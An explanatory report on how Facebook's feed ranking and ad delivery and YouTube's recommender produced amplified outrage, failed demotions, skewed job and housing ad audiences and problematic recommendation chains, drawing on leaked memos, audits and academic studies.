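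Outside data only partly support the parties' account. The analytics firm Sotrender examined Polish parties' public posts for a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts did well, but afterward negative messages were more likely to be widely shared. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned negative in 2015 after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere.

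The supply can also change without any party changing its tone. The far-right Confederation formed in late 2018, and the head of its social media team said, "I think we are good with emotional messages." By 2021 it had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. If a ranking favours anger, parties already good at angry messages will gain an audience even if their rivals stay polite. This would fit Sotrender's findings, though Confederation's supporters were also younger and keener than most, which would have helped it under any ranking.

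Researchers compared local US party pages on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, engagement with Republican pages had risen significantly on Facebook by autumn 2018, but not on Twitter. Political events that affected both platforms equally cannot explain this difference. However, one of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, cautioned that they could not say what had caused it without access to the algorithm.

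### Correcting the weights

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions from five likes to four. By July 2019 some staff were proposing to count several reactions, including "angry", as no more than a like, or to ignore them. At the last minute, managers dropped the plan for a worldwide change. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out", because the company did not want to treat some emotions as better than others.

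In 2020, after research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes. That September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Merrill and Oremus do not report how large these reductions were.

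The small number of angry reactions helps explain why the fix had so few drawbacks. Removing about 2 billion points from a weekly total of well over 100 billion would barely change most feeds, but it would push down the posts that had depended on those points.

Facebook also corrected how its ranking handled reshares. A model called "downstream MSI" estimated how many shares and comments a post would collect as it passed from one user to the next, and the ranking raised posts with high estimates. A user might therefore see a post because of how people further down the chain were predicted to react to it. In early tests, lowering this part of the score for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020.

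The change could work only on posts that a classifier recognised as civic or health-related. An undated internal Facebook memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, notes that the civic classifier missed a lot of civic content in many countries at risk of violence. The team therefore proposed a month-long test of three changes in those countries: removing the downstream model for all posts, slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and demoting posts that had passed through two or more reshares. Together, the changes would cover 3 per cent of users, with another 1 per cent as a control group.

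A colleague asked for evidence from the countries concerned, because one chart on reshares and misinformation used only American data. The team pointed to early results from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and said that the experiment would provide better data. Even staff who knew the ranking well enough to separate its parts had to run the experiment to learn which part mattered most. The test might have understated the benefit, because parties and publishers would have had little reason to tone down their posts while 97 per cent of users kept the old ranking.

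Staff discovered problems with other weights in the same way. A comment of a single full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Live video, which Facebook wanted to encourage, could have a weight of up to 600 likes. An internal document linked this weight to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor-quality videos. Facebook capped it at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

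### What Facebook could have foreseen

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit such abuse. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", saying that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders.

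Stone's point about divisions is reasonable, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim in the memos. They wrote that the ranking made angry posts more prominent and gave parties a reason to write them, which could be true even if Facebook was not the main cause of polarisation.

If people will exploit any optimisation, as Backstrom remarked, the designers of a formula that gave a comment up to 30 points should have expected posts written to provoke comments. One employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." A 2018 internal analysis titled "Does Facebook reward outrage" found that the more negative comments a post drew, the more likely users were to click its link, according to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*.

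Facebook's designers could hardly have calculated in advance how large the effect would be or which groups would respond most. They could not have worked out from the points table that a Polish party would report shifting to 80 per cent negative posts, or that "haha" and "wow" reactions would turn up with toxic posts while "love" and "sad" were comparatively safe.

By April 2019, though, Facebook had the parties' complaints in writing, and a data scientist had proposed limiting reshared posts from people the viewer neither knew nor followed. A year later Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, gave Zuckerberg a plan to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts. She recorded his condition in a note after the meeting: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

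In April 2020 staff also proposed action against pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 64 per cent of views of misinformation posted by pages, but only 19 per cent of all page views. The team gave the idea a lower priority after hearing Zuckerberg's feedback. Stone told TIME that researchers did pursue the idea, that initial results showed no significant impact, and that they were free to continue.

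Facebook could therefore have foreseen the kind of harm the 2018 change would cause, but not its extent, and from 2019 the harm continued largely by Facebook's choice. A/B tests are good at measuring how users respond to a change, so Facebook could have tested whether users would be less active if "angry" reactions had no weight in the ranking. Users turned out to be no less active, and an experiment in 2019 might have shown this a year earlier.

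### When demotion stopped working

Facebook also lowers the ranking of some posts without deleting them, which it calls demotion. It demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules, posts that its classifiers flag as likely violations, and posts that fact-checkers have rated false.

In 2019 a data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion. A demotion could halve a post's score. This dropped a 300-point post to 150, below many of its competitors, but left a billion-point post with 500 million, enough to stay at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Facebook staff had written both the boosts and the halving as simple rules, and each made sense on its own.

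A longer failure began in October 2021. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) is based on an internal report by the engineers who investigated it. They noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Instead of suppressing posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, the system was distributing them more widely, increasing views by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. It also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

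The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. They called it a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". The estimate covers views the fault could have affected, not views that contained harmful content.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident but played down its size. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said that the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking" on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. He said that engineers had traced them to a software bug, and TechHQ reports that he described the bug's reach as very small. The two accounts are compatible if the repeat offenders normally had a small share of all views. If that share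 were 1 per cent, for example, a 30 per cent rise would take it to 1.3 per cent.

According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Presumably another change that autumn triggered it, such as a change to other code, a retrained model or a different mix of posts. Meta's public explanation did not identify that change.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, explains why such faults are hard to trace. A model learns how much to rely on each input based on all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". If one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too, so engineers cannot adjust one part and assume that the rest will behave as before.

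A failed demotion could change the ranking model's predictions, making the failure harder to diagnose. Suppose posts from repeat offenders escape demotion for a week and attract extra comments. After retraining on those comments, the model predicts more engagement for similar posts. An engineer who starts investigating in the second week finds both high predictions and missing demotions, and may mistake the predictions for the original cause.

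Whether this happened at Facebook is unknown. Osborne blamed a bug, and programs without any machine learning can also contain faults that lie dormant for years. The incident is therefore better evidence that Facebook's engineers could not keep track of how their code worked as a whole than that they misunderstood its neural networks. Three of the company's engineers had described the ranking system as "incredibly complex, with many layers" in *Personalized ranking with machine learning* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). An employee wrote in a leaked note, catalogued in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), that they missed a withdrawn internal tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did. Such a tool would have provided some of what Creel calls run transparency, and engineers would want that kind of record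 when demotions fail one week and work the next.

Facebook's staff could see the view counts that alerted them to the problem. Sahar Massachi, a former member of the company's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system of this size, and asked how anyone outside would find out about them. The public learned about this bug from a leaked report, nearly three weeks after the fix.

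## Facebook's ad delivery: skewed audiences that no advertiser asked for

Facebook's users could not tell from their own feeds that demotions had failed. Outsiders can study the company's advertising system more easily, because anyone who buys an ad gets a running report on the age, gender and location of the people who saw it. Researchers have used these reports to show that Facebook can deliver a job ad mostly to men, or mostly to women, when the advertiser asked for neither.

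### How an ad reaches a user

An advertiser supplies an ad's text, image and link, sets a budget, and chooses a target audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. She also picks an objective, such as "reach" (show the ad to as many people as possible), "traffic" (get clicks) or "conversion" (get people to apply or buy). Facebook then decides which members of the target audience see the ad.

Each time there is space for an ad on someone's screen, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

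$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Facebook's models produce this estimate and the quality score. They generally set the bid too, since advertisers usually state a budget and let the platform bid for them.

This makes ad delivery a recommender. Advertisers' targeting narrows the candidate ads for a user, a model predicts how the user will respond to each one, and the system shows the ad with the highest score. This score differs from the weighted sum that ranks the feed mainly by including money. An advertiser knows her target audience but not the predictions, so she cannot tell which part of that audience will see her ad.

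### Identical targeting, different audiences

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to test whether delivery alone could skew an audience.

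Ali and colleagues first tested the effect of budget. When they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55 per cent men at the lowest budgets to under 45 per cent at the highest. The likely reason is that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of those auctions. To keep this effect out of their other experiments, the researchers ran the ads they wanted to compare at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that the ads faced the same competition and differed only in their content and link.

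An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience over 75 per cent male, and an ad for cosmetics reached one over 90 per cent female. The researchers then stripped both ads down to a link and a blank image and added the parts back one at a time. The text and headline made little difference, while the image restored nearly all of the skew.

They also advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five pictures, and linked each ad to real vacancies. The audience for the lumber job ads was over 90 per cent male. The audience for the janitor ads was over 65 per cent female, and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent female.

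Facebook does not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, which list race, they built a target audience of white voters from one part of the state and Black voters from another. By this measure, the audience was over 70 per cent white for the lumber ads, over 75 per cent Black for the janitor ads and 75 per cent Black for the taxi driver ads.

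These racial figures are less certain than the gender figures. If people around Raleigh responded more to lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, the difference would look like a racial one. The researchers ruled this out for housing ads by running each ad a second time with the regions swapped, but they did not do this for the job ads. The housing ads still showed a racial gap, with an audience that was 27 per cent white for luxury rentals and 49 per cent white for cheap houses for sale.

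### A test with images that people could not see

Some of the evidence already counted against the idea that users' reactions caused the skew. The system could learn within minutes to show a bodybuilding ad to more men if men were the first to click on it. But the skew was there from the start of delivery, and when Ali and colleagues swapped the images of two ads while they were running, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, without any significant change in how often men and women clicked.

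To remove viewers' reactions to the image altogether, the researchers used the transparency value that an image file can store for each pixel. They took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98 per cent transparent. Facebook displayed these copies as white squares, which the researchers confirmed by aiming the ads at themselves, but the files still contained the pictures. They ran the ten invisible pictures alongside the ten originals and five truly blank images, all with the same headline, text and link.

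When the ads targeted all American adults, men made up nearly 60 per cent of the audience for ads with invisible masculine pictures and about 45 per cent for ads with invisible feminine ones. In a smaller target audience the gap was about four percentage points, still too large to be explained by chance. In both cases, Facebook showed the ads with invisible pictures to much the same mix of men and women as the ads with the visible originals.

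The invisible pictures all looked like the same white square, so viewers had nothing to react to differently. Only software could tell the files apart, so an automated reading of the images must have steered the ads. The skew closely matched that of the visible originals, which suggests that people's reactions to those pictures added little to it in this test.

The test does not show what the software recognised in the pictures, or how much this automated reading contributed to the skew in the job ads. The invisible pictures ran with the "reach" objective, because Facebook increased their contrast under "traffic" and made them visible again. The job ads ran with "traffic" for 24 hours, which gave users' clicks more chance to influence delivery.

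### Jobs with equal qualifications

Facebook could still have argued that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. American law lets employers prefer people who meet the genuine requirements of a job, so a skew that reflected only qualifications might be legal. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers or in industries with different shares of women.

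| Job | More men in the existing workforce | More women in the existing workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellery shops |

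Someone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries, so the two driver ads should have reached the same proportion of women if Facebook had shown them based only on qualifications. The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, targeted the same audience with both, and repeated every comparison with three different audiences.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. For example, the Netflix ad reached a higher proportion of women than the Nvidia ad. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant skew, and the ninth was just over the threshold. Even if LinkedIn's delivery were neutral, nine such tests would produce at least one significant result more than a third of the time.

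The LinkedIn result does not prove that its delivery was neutral, though. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from their county. In one round, LinkedIn hid the county for 31 to 44 per cent of impressions, which left roughly 300 to 500 usable impressions per ad, too few to detect a gap smaller than about six to eight percentage points. The Facebook samples were often larger.

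These first ads used the conversion objective, so Facebook could argue that the advertiser had asked for people likely to apply. When the researchers repeated the Facebook comparisons with the reach objective, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job remained significant. The conversion objective therefore seems to increase the skew, but an advertiser who asks only for as many viewers as possible can still get a skewed audience.

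The paired ads rule out qualifications as the explanation, but differences in interest could still explain the skew. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, and the model may have predicted this correctly. Even an accurate prediction could keep women from hearing about a job at Domino's.

### How a click model learns gender without being told

Suppose an ad for a forestry job targets 500 men and 500 women, and 60 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women follow fishing pages. The model has data on who follows those pages but not on gender. Earlier ads showing forests and machinery drew clicks from 3 per cent of the people who follow fishing pages and 1 per cent of everyone else. After training on those clicks, the model predicts the same rates for the new ad.

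At a bid of $1 per click, ignoring the quality score, the forestry ad is worth 3 cents for someone who follows fishing pages and 1 cent for anyone else. If the best competing ad is worth 2 cents for every user, the forestry ad wins only the auctions for the 300 men and 50 women who follow fishing pages, so its audience is 86 per cent male.

The auction greatly amplifies the difference in predicted clicks. On average, the model predicts that 2.2 per cent of the men and 1.2 per cent of the women will click, a ratio of less than two to one. But six times as many men as women see the ad, because an ad that loses an auction does not appear.

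An engineer who searched this system for a rule about gender would not find one. If she deleted the data on fishing pages, the model could get much the same information from users' views of trucks or shaving products, just as Netflix's model could reconstruct race from viewing history. Deleting every input that correlates with gender would leave very little data for predicting clicks. Retraining is unlikely to correct the skew, because women who never see the ad cannot click on it.

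Facebook's Lookalike tool finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook replaced it for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audiences, which did not use attributes such as age and gender to find similar people. An outside audit by Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, which Imana and colleagues cite, found that the demographic bias persisted.

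### Meta's defence and the limits of the evidence

In an earlier lawsuit over discriminatory ads, Facebook argued that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The paired experiments contradict this, because Facebook delivered the two ads to different people even though the advertiser made the same choices for both.

The defence that ads should be relevant is stronger. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the country music ad went to an audience that was 80 per cent white and the hip-hop ad to one that was 13 per cent white. Few people would object to this, and the researchers do not claim that skewed delivery is wrong in itself. But American law prohibits discrimination in ads for jobs, housing and credit.

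Delivery statistics can show that the platform's choices caused a skew, but not which part of the system was responsible. An outsider can't tell whether the model received gender as an input, inferred it from other data, or responded to the image's content in a way that merely correlates with gender. The government later alleged that Meta's algorithms did use sex and race, but the company settled before the claim was tested at trial. The researchers also measured only their own ads, so their figures do not give the average skew of all lumber or housing ads on Facebook.

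Meta's staff could have found the gender skew without any special method, because the company already gave advertisers a breakdown of audiences by gender. Researchers had also suggested before 2019 that delivery could produce skewed audiences. The size of the skew for a particular ad would have been much harder to foresee. Few designers would have guessed, for example, that an image invisible to people would shift an audience by about 15 percentage points.

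### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case under that law to challenge algorithmic discrimination. Meta agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $115,054. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce skew in the delivery of those ads.

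Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. For each ad, it compares two distributions. One is the share of all recent ad impressions on Meta that went to each demographic group within the ad's target audience ($E_g$ for group $g$). The other is the share of this ad's own impressions that went to each group ($D_g$). The variance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

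If men and women each received half of the recent impressions, but 40 per cent of the ad's impressions went to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is 10 per cent. That is the share of the ad's impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to remove the skew.

The VRS measures this variance repeatedly while an ad runs and adjusts the bid for particular users to reduce it, so it does not need to predict how the ad will skew. Meta uses the gender that users report, but it has to estimate race from surnames and zip codes.

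The part of the system that chooses each adjustment receives the latest variance and an embedding that summarises the user, but not the user's gender or race. It could hardly shift an ad from women towards men unless that embedding contained information about gender, so the correction relies on the same correlations that made deleting the attributes useless.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it had agreed targets with Meta, which the company had to reach in stages by the end of that year. They specify what proportion of housing ads must stay below a given variance. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the full targets were:

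| Variance no higher than | By sex | By estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% of ads | 81.0% of ads |
| 5% | 84.5% of ads | 61.0% of ads |

The parties appointed the consulting firm Guidehouse to check compliance. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Guidehouse verified that the VRS had met the agreed standards. Guidehouse recalculated the proportion of ads that met each limit and got the same figures as Meta, but it used aggregated data that Meta had supplied. The recalculation therefore confirms Meta's arithmetic but provides much less assurance about the data.

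### What an outside test of the VRS found

In a 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the VRS on. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the VRS. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in every pair and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by gender was smaller to begin with. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured it, the variance was below 5 per cent even without the VRS.

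The researchers could not see Meta's target distribution, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS. This may make the VRS look somewhat better than it is, because those ads tend to be close to their own average. The raw figures for the hair product avoid this problem. Its audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the VRS and 43 to 44 per cent with it.

Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55 to 60 per cent Black. They tried this with only one product and three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta applies a weaker correction to these ads than to ads for which the settlement sets targets.

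On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.8 per cent fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 per cent more. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, so the VRS reduced the skew partly by showing the ad to fewer people. When the researchers instead divided a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, they nearly always reached more people in every group than with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS.

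The targets count impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every ad the same weight, whatever its size. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not claim that Meta does it.

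Meta planned to extend the VRS to ads for insurance and other financial products in early 2025. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024. Under the 2023 agreement, court oversight ran through 27 June 2026. Unless the court or the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to the reviewer's checks, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to the company. Outsiders can still repeat the paired test, which would cost about $1,440 at $20 an ad.

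## YouTube: why audits of its recommendations disagree

Facebook tells advertisers who saw their ads, but YouTube gives outsiders no comparable report on its recommendations. Researchers have instead studied them by imitating viewers with software, recruiting real viewers and building a copy of the site. Their conclusions appear to conflict, even though YouTube's engineers have published papers on how the recommender works.

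### What the engineers published

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a recommender system that Google had rebuilt with deep learning. According to The Morning Paper's 2016 summary, the system had about one billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of examples. One network retrieves candidate videos using the average embedding of the videos a user has watched, plus search history, location and demographic data. A second network scores the candidates by expected watch time.

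To make the network predict minutes rather than clicks, the engineers weight the training examples. An impression that led to a click counts in proportion to the time watched, and an ignored impression counts once. If $N$ impressions led to $k$ clicks with watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the odds that the network learns are

$$\text{odds} = \frac{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_k}{N-k}$$

When clicks are rare, these odds are close to the average watch time per impression. Suppose a video with a misleading thumbnail gets 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions, but viewers leave after half a minute. Its odds are 25 minutes of watch time divided by the 950 impressions without a click, or 0.026. A cookery lesson that gets 20 clicks of five minutes each from 1,000 impressions has odds of 100/980, or 0.102, so it ranks higher with fewer than half the clicks.

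A reader of the 2016 paper could therefore predict that YouTube would recommend clickbait less. YouTube reports in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as it began using watch time in its recommendations. But nobody could work out from the 2016 paper which videos will hold a particular viewer's attention. As at Booking.com and Netflix, live results were "not always correlated with offline experiments", so Covington and colleagues relied on live tests for the final decision.

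They also had to correct a bias towards old videos, which came from training on past data. They gave the network the age of each training example as an input, then set that age to zero when making live recommendations.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later ranking model with several objectives. The model predicts engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, notes that engineers tune the weights on these predictions by hand and that Zhao, Hong and colleagues do not disclose the exact objective.

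The 2019 model also corrects for position bias. People click on the top video partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on their clicks can mistake its own earlier ranking for their taste. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that receives the position:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{click}}) = f(\text{user}, \text{video}) + g(\text{position})$$

The logit is the number the model converts into a probability. During training, $g$ accounts for the advantage of a high position, which leaves $f$ to represent the viewer's interest. The live system ranks videos without the position input. This method corrects for where a video appeared in the list, but not for videos missing from the log.

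The published descriptions go out of date quickly. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed the system to "focus on satisfaction" in 2016, the year the watch-time paper came out. YouTube now asks viewers to rate videos in surveys and uses the answers to estimate how much of their watch time they consider valuable. According to Social Media Today, YouTube has said the homepage and the "Watch Next" list have separate ranking models. In 2025 Google researchers described PLUM, a method that adapts a pre-trained language model to generate codes for the videos it recommends. None of these publications gives the weights used on the live site.

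Even a model's training can surprise its engineers. Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* that larger and more sophisticated models are more likely to become unstable during training, with errors that grow instead of shrinking.

### Home videos of children

In June 2019, Max Fisher and Amanda Taub reported in the New York Times that YouTube had been recommending family videos of children to people who watched sexual content. Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch had found the pattern while studying YouTube in Brazil. Their program opened videos, followed the recommendations thousands of times and recorded which videos led to which. Some chains of recommendations led from sexual videos of adults to ordinary clips of children. A ten-year-old girl near Rio de Janeiro had uploaded one such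 clip, of herself and a friend playing in a pool, and it reached 400,000 views.

The problem was the sequence of recommendations and the audience it brought to the clips. Each clip was innocent, so checking them one by one against YouTube's rules would not have revealed the problem.

YouTube had disabled comments on many videos of minors earlier that year. In June it said it was limiting recommendations of videos showing minors in risky situations. It declined to stop recommending videos of children altogether, saying this would hurt creators who depend on recommendations for their audience.

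Co-viewing data can produce such a pattern without anyone designing it. Suppose two families in different cities each upload a clip of their children. Each clip has 100 viewers, of whom 40 are relatives and friends and 60 belong to a group of 1,000 people who seek out such clips.

If members of the group choose clips independently, 6 per cent of them have watched the second clip, so on average 3.6 of the first clip's 100 viewers have watched both. On a platform with 100 million users, only one user in a million has watched the second clip, which makes the first clip's viewers 36,000 times as likely as the average user to have seen it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small group can link two videos that have almost no other audience.

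A model trained on this record may represent the clips as similar and recommend one after the other. The feedback loop then strengthens the link. This can happen without any data indicating that the clips show children or why these people watch them. A popular music video is less vulnerable to this because its other viewers outnumber any small group.

YouTube's engineers could have known that their system linked videos that shared viewers, but to foresee this result they also needed to know that this audience existed and what it watched. They could have checked, because YouTube had the viewing records, and three outside researchers found the chains with a program that followed public recommendations. The researchers' method showed which links the system offered, but not how many of the views came through them.

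### Four tests of the "rabbit hole"

Most of the public argument has been about politics. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish two alleged problems: filter bubbles, which supply more of the views a person already watches, and rabbit holes, which supply increasingly extreme ones.

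Early audits could hardly test either claim for regular users. A 2022 overview, *Systematic review*, found that most of them followed recommendations from a starting video without giving the account a personal history. Later researchers dealt with this in different ways:

- Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained sock puppets on partisan videos.
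- Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recruited people who let a browser extension record what they watched and what YouTube recommended.
- Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had bots replay real people's viewing before following the recommendations.
- Liu and colleagues let people choose videos on an imitation of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers controlled.

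| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | 100,000 sock puppets in five political groups | Early and late recommendations in a chain of 20 | Share from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video | Little rise in extremity, but more problematic channels |
| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | 1,181 American adults in 2020 | Subscribers and non-subscribers | 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of time on extremist channels | Viewers arrive largely through subscriptions and outside links |
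| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Bots based on 125 viewing histories | The person's next 60 videos and 60 recommended ones | "Up next" videos scored 0.029 lower on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08 | Recommendations moderate partisan viewing |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 recruits in four experiments | Slanted and balanced recommendations | The only significant attitude shifts were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Little short-term effect on opinions |

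These studies measure different things, and much of the apparent conflict disappears once each number is set beside its comparison.

### One result, two baselines

Each of Haroon's sock puppets watched 100 videos from one political category for 30 seconds each, then recorded its homepage and followed a chain of "up next" recommendations. For puppets trained on very right-wing videos, the first video on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time. For puppets trained on centrist videos, the figure was 24.1 per cent.

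The right-wing puppets got a very right-wing video in first place 65.5 per cent of the time, 2.7 times as often as the centrist puppets, so the system clearly reproduced their politics. But everything they had watched in training was very right-wing, so the homepage was about a third less partisan than their viewing history. The result therefore counts as amplification relative to the centrist puppets but moderation relative to the user's own viewing.

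Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a person's own viewing as the baseline. They drew histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and gave each chosen history to four bots. All four watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others took the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. For each step, the researchers calculated

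$$\text{gap} = \text{partisanship of the person's video} - \text{partisanship of the bot's video}$$

Adjusted for viewing history, the gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. On average, then, a heavy far-right viewer who switched to following only YouTube's recommendations would have watched less partisan material.

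That average describes individual steps poorly. In the researchers' regression, the number of steps and past viewing explain only 3 to 7 per cent of the variation in the gap.

The baseline also includes some of the recommender's earlier influence, which the experiment is trying to remove. Suppose a man found a far-right channel through a YouTube recommendation in September and returned to it by habit all autumn. In his November history, those visits would count as his own preference. The bots can show whether following YouTube's recommendations from then on would make his viewing more partisan, but not whether earlier recommendations helped form his taste.

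### Bots do not choose as people do

Haroon's puppets followed every recommendation in the chain, so their results show what the system offers someone who always accepts. Even then, the increase in extremity was slight. On a scale from −1 for the left to +1 for the right, the average for very right-wing videos in the chain moved from 0.77 to 0.79. The share of such videos was 70 per cent above its starting level after one step but only 37 per cent above it after twenty.

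The findings on "problematic" channels allow two very different headlines. Such channels supplied at most 2.5 per cent of recommendations, yet 36 per cent of puppets encountered at least one. Both figures can describe the same chains. If each recommendation has a 2.2 per cent chance of coming from one of these channels, the chance of meeting at least one in 20 is

$$1 - 0.978^{20} \approx 0.36$$

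People can quote the small number to defend YouTube or the large one to criticize it. The list of 4,150 channels is also broad, with categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" next to "QAnon" and "WhiteIdentitarian", so a user who encounters one of these channels has not necessarily encountered extremism.

Bots that replay real users' viewing histories are more realistic, but only until they start choosing videos by a rule. Hosseinmardi's bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers could not rule out that this changed the recommendations.

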